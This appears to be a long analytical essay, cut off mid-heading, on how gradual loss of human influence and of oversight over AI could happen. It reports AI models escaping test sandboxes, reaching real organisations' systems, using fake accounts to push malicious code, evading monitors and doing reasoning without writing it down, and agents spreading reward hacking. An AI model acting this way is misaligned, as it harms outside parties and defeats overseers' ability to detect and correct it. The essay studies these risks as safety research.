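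Whether people keep their influence over institutions depends largely on whether capable AI would help them cooperate. In the online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one participant imagines neighbouring governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make commitments that the others could not ignore, or refuse a complicated compromise because it could lead to a loss of power later. The participant does not know which would happen, and nobody has evidence from such diplomats.

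The objections do much more to weaken the claim that all humans would lose influence than the claim that most would. The commenter who brought up property thinks extreme concentration of power in human hands is the more likely danger, and asks for one simple story, plausible at every step, in which no human ends up in charge. Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* also treats concentration of power and systemic control loss as separate routes to catastrophe. The two might feel much the same to someone with no shares and no friends in government, but if power is concentrated in human hands, someone could still decide to give the influence back.

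### What hiring data show

Labour data offer some evidence on the first step in the argument, that AI replaces workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, examined US payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data.

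Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not let many more go. Young people's employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complemented workers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, perhaps because much of what they know comes from practice and isn't written down.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before people widely used generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They report that the gap persists when they control for remote work, but Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared once they separated exposure to AI from exposure to working from home. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior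 jobs* reports that they analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. Their data end in 2025, however, and the American gap continued to widen in 2026.

Canadian data give little support for a large effect of AI on employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the job. They could not tell whether recent trends were due to AI or to other causes, such as the recovery from the pandemic and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

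In France, Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France drew on a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. These expectations are weaker evidence than payroll records would be. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, considers it too early for studies to determine AI's total effect on employment.

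Even if AI had caused the whole American gap, a change in hiring would not measure lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes influence as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A 23-year-old whom no software company will hire can still vote, sue and organise. Payroll data would also miss the influence lost when an official keeps her job but now approves whatever the system drafts.

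Statisticians could better measure people's influence over institutions by tracking the share of public revenue that comes from wages, or how much a strike still reduces an industry's output. They could also compare what most voters want with what governments do, though the two have often differed for reasons unrelated to AI.

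## How oversight of AI systems could weaken

An official who oversees an AI system's drafts has to see what the system did, recognise a bad draft and have time to send it back. If she approves whatever it drafts, her oversight is only formal. Engineers who build AI models and companies that use them need the same things. Several ordinary changes could leave all of them less able to oversee AI without anyone choosing that.

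The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, interviewed 25 experts for a report in May 2026. Its summary of the findings, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. But these techniques depend on features that later systems may not have, such as reasoning in text that people can read. AISI identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and warned that some of the loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of these features.

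### Trust and skill

Someone who keeps finding an AI system's work correct has good reason to check less of it, but how much less depends on which errors matter. Suppose an engineer reads 300 code changes written by AI and finds no faults. If each change independently had a 1% chance of being faulty, and she would notice any fault, the chance of 300 clean changes would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But if the system makes 10,000 changes a month, a rate just under 1% still means almost 100 faulty changes, and one of those could disable an alarm. Her 300 checks are weak evidence about rare, serious faults and about the harder tasks she may hand over next.

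Checking AI's work also takes skill, which people may lose once they stop doing the work themselves. The fractions and endoscopy studies that Chin and colleagues cite suggest this, but neither measured how well people supervise AI. An editor who no longer writes can often still spot a bad paragraph, but it is less clear that a programmer who no longer programs can still spot a security flaw in code written in a way she never would have chosen.

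Some people may never learn to review the work of AI systems. American payroll data suggest that employers have been hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI since 2022. If this continues, there could be a shortage of experienced reviewers in ten years, even if today's reviewers keep their skills.

### Drift at an AI developer

The most detailed account of how these changes could combine in one organisation comes from an outside review of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation, and Google DeepMind's tests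 suggested that it did not have both.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for routes to severe harm that the safety case had missed. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They describe one route that doesn't require scheming. Teams first use AI for low-risk work, such as writing documentation and tests for small pieces of code. The model does well, so they give it more freedom and watch it less. It takes over tasks from senior engineers, and eventually writes most of the new software or runs much of the research.

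By then the staff may not recognise when something has gone wrong, and their safety checks may no longer suit a codebase that the staff only partly understand. To control a system, people must know what state it is in and be able to intervene. The reviewers therefore conclude that "functional control degrades even if the model remains aligned".

They consider this kind of drift, which requires nothing unusual of the AI, highly plausible wherever a company lacks robust oversight. They rate the plausibility of a misaligned model deliberately weakening the company's defences as only low to moderate, though rising.

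The reviewers who wrote this risk analysis had little contact with Google DeepMind, and they do not report that such drift has happened there. Their main evidence is that organisations in other safety-conscious industries have drifted in similar ways. Those industries also have decades of practice in resisting drift. Airlines, for example, use simulators to make pilots rehearse failures they will probably never face in flight. The reviewers agree that active countermeasures can resist drift.

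The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also point out that a case of this kind can expire through normal product development. Google DeepMind meant the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. During those months, its engineers would be trying to make the models better at planning and at understanding people, because customers want that, and the same abilities would help a model to scheme. The reviewers found no measurable condition that would show the case had expired.

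### Work that outruns its checkers

A reviewer who reads 40 code changes in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If AI multiplies the number of changes by ten and the team stays the same size, each reviewer has 72 seconds per change or must skip nine out of ten. A sensible team would skip the harmless changes and spend its time on code that handles payments or passwords, which works as long as someone can tell in advance which changes are harmless.

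Even without AI, software can do damage before anyone can react. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues cite two cases to dispute Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. That loss is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the second case meets it. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In both cases, a single faulty change got past the normal checks.

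AI adds to the problem because many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, whereas a hundred employees would usually make different ones. People overseeing AI also have well-known weaknesses, including automation bias (a tendency to accept what a machine suggests) and alert fatigue (dismissing a real alarm after many false ones). The reviewers criticize Google DeepMind for relying on human oversight without specifying what it consisted of.

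### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text has become one of the best sources of information about what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring it as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended investing in the method but warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

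The evidence was still reassuring in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning was somewhat reliable.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. By December, AISI had found that many of the properties that make a model monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding, based on properties that AISI tracks when it tests models before release.

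One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to leave the content out, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do this in normal use.

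A third test used a monitor that could see only a model's actions. AISI asked models to get out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so these undetected successes make up about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

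Researchers partly know why this is happening. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues compared the effects of different stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Researchers score the result by its perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture improve this ability too. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models produced, can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

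Developers want pretraining to lower perplexity. If the finding holds, they will make models harder to monitor as they improve them, even if no one intends to hide anything. draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and called on all the leading developers to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has.

Wang and colleagues describe their two measures as imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and solving competition mathematics differs from planning harm. They nevertheless expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

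Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been degraded. These results are encouraging, but it is not clear that the method stops a model from doing part of its reasoning without writing it down.

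### Checking AI with AI

When there is too much for people to read, developers use AI to read it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it is circular for a company to go further and use AI to build and evaluate the safety systems that will constrain later AI. A flaw in that work, deliberate or accidental, could lower the standard that the next model has to meet.

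Anthropic's experience in the summer of 2026 shows both the value and limits of such checking. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, this disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems.

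The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search the company then ran. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

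Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 85 working years, so Anthropic could not have done the wider search without AI. But it discovered the gap in the first search only because it had to prepare documents for an outsider.

### What happened in the tests

All four incidents occurred during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

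The models' behaviour varied. Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that an older model recognised a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, but assumed it had permission because it could reach the company's system from the test network. A research model also treated the internet as simulated at first, but it changed its conclusion when it recognised a real company's name, and left the company alone.

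Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two recurring problems in the models. The first, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, was Claude's tendency to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. It also blamed its own failure of operational security.

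AISI had a separate incident while testing Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

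### Accumulation or isolated errors?

Anthropic's four cases could be isolated errors, since all of them came from one partner's tests and one kind of misconfiguration. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), the first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate may understate the risk, because many of those runs may never have given the model a way to reach a real system. In AISI's test, where the model had internet access, the rate was 21%, though the test covered only one model attempting one challenge.

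Some facts fit accumulation better. Anthropic already knew about both faults, having described them in its system cards (the documents it publishes about each model's testing), but it kept running tests that relied on a closed network. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, which is one reason to recheck older models. The company began looking only after a competitor reported something similar.

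Several weaknesses that did little harm separately did more in combination. That could happen in any year, so it does not establish the first premise, that such weaknesses build up faster than people repair them. To establish it, researchers would have to find that the rate of incidents rose across comparable tests over several years, or that known faults were staying unrepaired for longer. A handful of incidents from one year is not enough evidence, and some repairs followed quickly. For instance, AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

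### How strong the evidence is

In an October 2026 assessment, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They gave the same rating to six of the eight properties they examined, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies conflicted. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, "weakly implausible" because the evidence leaned against it.

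That last rating may already be out of date. It is based on models from mid-2025 or earlier, and by May 2026 AISI was reporting that leading models could increasingly recognise when they were being tested and adjust their behaviour. A further complication is that the models in the incidents treated the real world as a test.

None of the 19 studies was a good guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers can never responsibly get evidence of real-world behaviour for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should let a model copy itself across the real internet to find out whether it can. The 2026 incidents accidentally provided a little of this evidence. They happened on real systems, but the models had been told these were not real, so the incidents are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they would knowingly do.

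The assessment covers only active loss of control, not misplaced trust, lost skill or organisational drift. There is even less evidence about those, and much of it is analogy. The evidence is strongest for unwritten reasoning, which both AISI and OpenAI have measured directly.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities that a loss of control would require. In the ten months since, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have entered real organisations' systems, and AISI has recorded the jump from 6 to 40 minutes in unwritten reasoning. None of this meets the report's definition of loss of control, but anyone who relies on the February judgement needs to test current models again.

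### Whether the repairs are working

Outside scrutiny has become more serious since the summer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. For the investigation of the four incidents, METR has wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

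Developers also quickly tightened security around their tests, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that they cannot contain problems they fail to detect.

The improvement in the models themselves is the hardest to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is better training, in which case *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) may be right that models are getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. The other is that the newer models could tell they were being tested, which would make their good behaviour much weaker evidence of how they would act in real use. Researchers would normally check the models' written reasoning to find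 out which explanation is right, but a model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down may leave less evidence there.

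## How separate factors strengthen one another

The second premise is that the factors strengthen one another, so that they do more damage together than they would separately. For example, a model that writes down less of its reasoning gives reviewers less to check, and reviewers who never learned to do the work themselves understand less of what they can see. The factors could combine in several ways, some much less worrying than others.

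### Adding, multiplying and sharing a cause

Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 code changes a month and 1% of them contain a serious fault. An automated monitor misses 10% of the faults, and a human reviewer misses 20% of those the monitor lets through. Of the ten faults a month, an average of 0.2 get past both checks (10 × 0.1 × 0.2), or one every five months. If all three rates double, so that 2% of changes are faulty, the monitor misses 20% and the reviewer misses 40%, then 1.6 faults a month get through, eight times as many. The increase is eightfold because the rates multiply. If the factors added up, like hours lost to power cuts and broken laptops, doubling them all would only double the total.

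Multiplication can also help the company, because halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, and a perfect reviewer would bring the result to zero however bad the monitor was.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the monitor miss faults independently of each other. If both rely on the agent's own explanation of its code, they may miss the same faults. In the worst case, the reviewer catches nothing that the monitor missed, and one fault a month gets through instead of 0.2.

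Competition can be a shared cause on a larger scale. A company in a hurry makes more changes, hires fewer reviewers and turns off a monitor that raises too many alarms. All three factors get worse together, even if none of them affects the others, and an observer could easily think that one led to the next. Repairing one factor helps the rest if they drive one another, but if competition drives them all, the repair probably won't hold while the pressure lasts.

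Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, make a similar distinction for crises that spread between global systems such as finance and food. They call the shared causes "common stresses". In "domino effects", one crisis sets off another, and in "inter-systemic feedbacks", the effects also return to the system where they started. Only the last is a loop, and PIK, the Potsdam climate research institute, notes in its summary of the paper that such feedbacks can dampen a crisis as well as escalate it. Shared causes may be the easiest to study. The Cascade Institute (2025) argues that researchers can track and model slow stresses, whereas the events that trigger a crisis are largely random.

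### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose a ministry cuts 100 of its monthly checks on AI decisions. Its officials then find fewer errors, conclude that the system has improved, and cut another 50 checks. That leads them to cut 25 more, and so on. Each round returns a fraction *g* of the change before it, here 0.5. For an original change of 1, the total effect *T* is

*T* = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

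Multiplying both sides by *g* gives the same series without its first term, so *gT* = *T* − 1 and *T* = 1/(1 − *g*) whenever *g* is below 1. The ministry cuts 200 checks in total.

| *g* | Effect after two rounds of feedback | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | no limit |

At *g* = 1 every round repeats the original change in full, and above 1 each round is bigger than the last.

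The same increase in *g* has a much larger effect when *g* is already high. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20, and if another such step takes *g* to 1, the total grows without limit. Yet after only two rounds, these last three cases are very hard to tell apart, because the effect so far is 2.71, 2.85 or 3. Better evidence could take a long time to arrive. If each round takes three months and *g* is 0.95, 90% of the total effect takes about 11 years to appear.

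Several weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. A loop with *g* = 0.3 multiplies a change by only 1.4, but three such loops acting on the same thing return 0.9 of the change in each round and multiply it by 10. This is the most precise form of the worry that individually harmless factors could be dangerous together. Balancing feedback reduces the effect. If it removes 0.4 of the change in each round, *g* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the change is multiplied by 2 instead of 10. Jedlička complains that accounts of gradual loss omit balancing feedback, and including it could make a large difference to their conclusions.

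Long loops also tend to be weaker than they look, because a loop's *g* is the product of the fraction of a change that each link passes on. If three links each pass on 80% of a change, *g* is about 0.51, and the loop only doubles the original change.

Real loops are more complicated than this, because the ministry cannot cut more checks than it has and *g* may change as the loop runs. Nobody has measured *g* for the loops that would matter most, such as those between companies and governments.

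### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh describes how a small disturbance could become a catastrophe in four steps. It starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The fault then propagates, for instance because other models depend on the first or train on the data it corrupted. It is amplified when further systems build on the faulty output, or when its effects feed back and enlarge it. The last step is a transition, in which the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. She adds that as damage accumulates, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to reinforce the others, which would raise *g* in the arithmetic above.

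In her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", this happens in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. AI assistants spread personalised propaganda and fake videos until reasoned public debate is almost impossible. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors and use networks of these devices to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread from authoritarian states to democracies, and people who assume they are being watched censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

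Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts crash financial markets that manipulation had already destabilised, and the crash leads to riots. People who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order. Small errors in AI systems become large ones under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

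The scenario shows one failure causing another more clearly than it shows risks reinforcing each other. Before the cyberattack, most of the feedback Kasirzadeh describes stays within one of the six risks. For example, a successful manipulation makes its victim easier to manipulate again, and trading algorithms amplify one another's swings. The links between risks mostly appear after the attack, and they run in one direction, from each failure to the next. To support the claim that the factors strengthen one another over many years, the scenario would need to show effects in both directions, such as unemployment worsening surveillance and surveillance then worsening unemployment. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these shifting feedbacks and test them against history and experiments.

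Some of the individual links have precedents. Engineers have studied how the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. On 6 May 2010, a single large sell order set off selling by high-frequency trading algorithms, and the resulting crash briefly erased almost $1 trillion in US market value. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market collapsed in minutes after a years-long switch to automated trading. The crash is an equally good precedent for recovery, since leading US share indices fell and recovered within half an hour.

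### Economy, culture and state

Institutions restrain one another, which could limit a loss of influence across society. States regulate markets, for example, and voters remove governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the links that make this correction possible can just as easily spread the damage. Companies pay for advertising, own media and lobby politicians. States decide which contracts are valid and what schools teach. Culture affects how people vote, and a stigma on an industry can leave it short of skilled staff.

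AI could turn these links into a loop. Suppose an AI company grows rich because other firms replace their workers with its products. It spends some of the money on lobbying and on making people comfortable with AI in courts and schools. Politicians then relax the rules, government departments buy more AI, and the company has more money for further lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies with large investments in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

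Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. But in many countries doctors and campaigners eventually changed those attitudes, and governments raised taxes and banned smoking indoors. The same links that let the industry do damage also let others correct it. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the links themselves favour neither side, but it also means that knowing the links exist doesn't help much in predicting who will win.

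They add that using one institution to restrain another can leave people more dependent on the one doing the restraining. Redistribution, for example, would leave them dependent on the state. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture gains the power to decide what they may see. Giving citizens more say over the government would limit that power, but it would also expose the government more directly to any effect AI has had on public opinion.

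The same pressures also act on the economy, culture and the state. States compete over AI for economic and military advantage, and companies that build it have reason to resist regulation that would cut their profits. So all three institutions could drift in the same direction even if the links between them were weak.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a cultural pressure against exploitation by AI. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who do well by choosing culture that helps them flourish. The essay doesn't present this as a conclusive argument. The pressure works only if people can see the harm in time and trace it to its source, which was difficult even with cigarettes.

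The links in these two accounts have very different support:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| One failure in a power grid causes others | Observed |
| Trading algorithms set one another off | Observed in 2010, with a quick recovery |
| Surveillance makes people censor themselves | Some evidence, partly from correlations |
| Companies use wealth to influence policy and attitudes | Observed, as with tobacco |
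| States that need taxpayers less also listen to them less | Disputed evidence from oil states |
| Blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and then wars | Supposed |
| AI profits buy influence that leads to more AI profits | Each link has precedents, but the strength of the loop is supposed |
| Economy, culture and state weaken one another until people cannot recover their influence | Supposed |

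The best-supported links are mostly short and within a single system, but the argument depends most on the long loops in the last two rows, whose *g* could be anywhere from negligible to above 1.

### An experiment on one link

Researchers can measure how bad behaviour spreads from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. He told them not to use tricks to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

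When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect of copying. The cheats came from the teams themselves, so the same problem may have led several teammates to cheat independently. Vaid also ran experiments that controlled what each agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model that most of the experiments used, and from 17% to 58% in another. The 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, apparently because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

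Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Other agents seem to take both permission and a working method from an accepted cheat, and to lose only the permission when it is rejected.

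Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but it reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. That gap also reflects both copying and other causes, because Vaid chose only where to place the planted cheater, not which agents would be next to other cheaters. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat.

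The spread had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in its tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The strength of the link therefore depends heavily on the model and the setting.

Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents whose bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. However, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mostly have encouraged agents that were likely to cheat anyway.

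None of this measures the links between institutions. Vaid's agents were mostly copies of one model that read the same kind of file and worked on the same kind of problem. A finance ministry and a television channel differ far more, and they respond over years, through elections, budgets and lawsuits. The experiments also measured how cheating leads to more cheating, but the larger argument depends on one kind of change causing another, such as lower tax revenue from workers making a government less responsive to them. The experiments do show that testing agents one at a time can greatly underestimate how badly a group of them will behave.

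### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers have long known that a system can fail even when every part works. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures "normal accidents" because he expected them in any system that is complex enough and has little slack between its parts. Safety analysts using older methods look for the component that broke, so they can miss these accidents.

The System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) instead treats an accident as a failure of control. Its method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Second, they diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. Third, they look for cases where someone could create danger by failing to take a control action, taking it unnecessarily, taking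 it at the wrong time, or continuing it for too long or not long enough. Fourth, they work out why those cases might occur.

A company might monitor its coding agent after each session ends. The agent writes a plausible change, the reviewer follows the rules and approves it, and the monitor correctly flags it as dangerous an hour later, when the change is already running. Nobody made a mistake and no part of the process malfunctioned, but the warning came too late to be useful.

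In December 2025, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues applied STPA to a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system. They produced a list of ways to lose control, which safety staff can use as prompts. Some involve no fault in the AI. For instance, managers may know that they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so, or a regulator may relax a rule because a lucky year without accidents made it look unnecessary. The researchers tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats, and found that many of the prompts applied.

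The study also left out both systems with several AI agents and harmful effects that pass from one organisation to another. The second premise depends most on those interactions, so the study supports it mainly within one organisation.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) analyses a generic AI developer that lets a coding agent work on its own software. It uses STPA to identify cases like the late warning, including one in which the order to shut down the agent comes after the harm. It combines STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines what happens when several activities are at the acceptable end of their normal range at once.

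In one pattern, the factors share a cause. Over some months, teams grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures produce them all, so the safeguards weaken together. In another pattern, the agent's written explanation persuades the reviewer before the reviewer looks at the code, so two checks can miss the same faults.

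A third pattern is a feedback loop. The agent writes code, the company adds that code to its software, and the agent reads the software as background for its next task. Over many rounds, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If that judgement is consistently biased, the bias becomes part of the tests that should catch it.

Carlucci and colleagues also looked at what AI developers publish about their safety arrangements. They found a named role with authority to widen an AI system's deployment, but none with authority to narrow it. Companies may well have someone who can narrow deployment but not say so publicly.

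The two studies share an author, Sean Fillingham, so they are not fully independent. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used language models to suggest some of the patterns. They don't claim that any of the patterns occurs in practice, and they did not estimate how likely or severe the patterns are, because the necessary data are inside the companies.

A developer could use its own records to find out which pattern it has. If every team grants more exceptions just before a product launch, the increases probably share a cause. If one team cuts its checks, records fewer faults as a result and then cuts its checks again, the developer has found a loop, and the ratio of each cut to the previous one gives a rough estimate of *g*.

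## How slow change can end in a sudden one

Reinforcing feedback can make a change much larger without making it sudden. In a loop that feeds back 90% of each change, each round adds less than the one before, so the change slows down. The third premise, that slow change can end abruptly, therefore needs another mechanism. The candidates are a threshold between two stable states, a cascade through closely linked systems, exponential growth that people overlook while it is small, and a hidden weakness that a trigger exposes.

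### Two stable states

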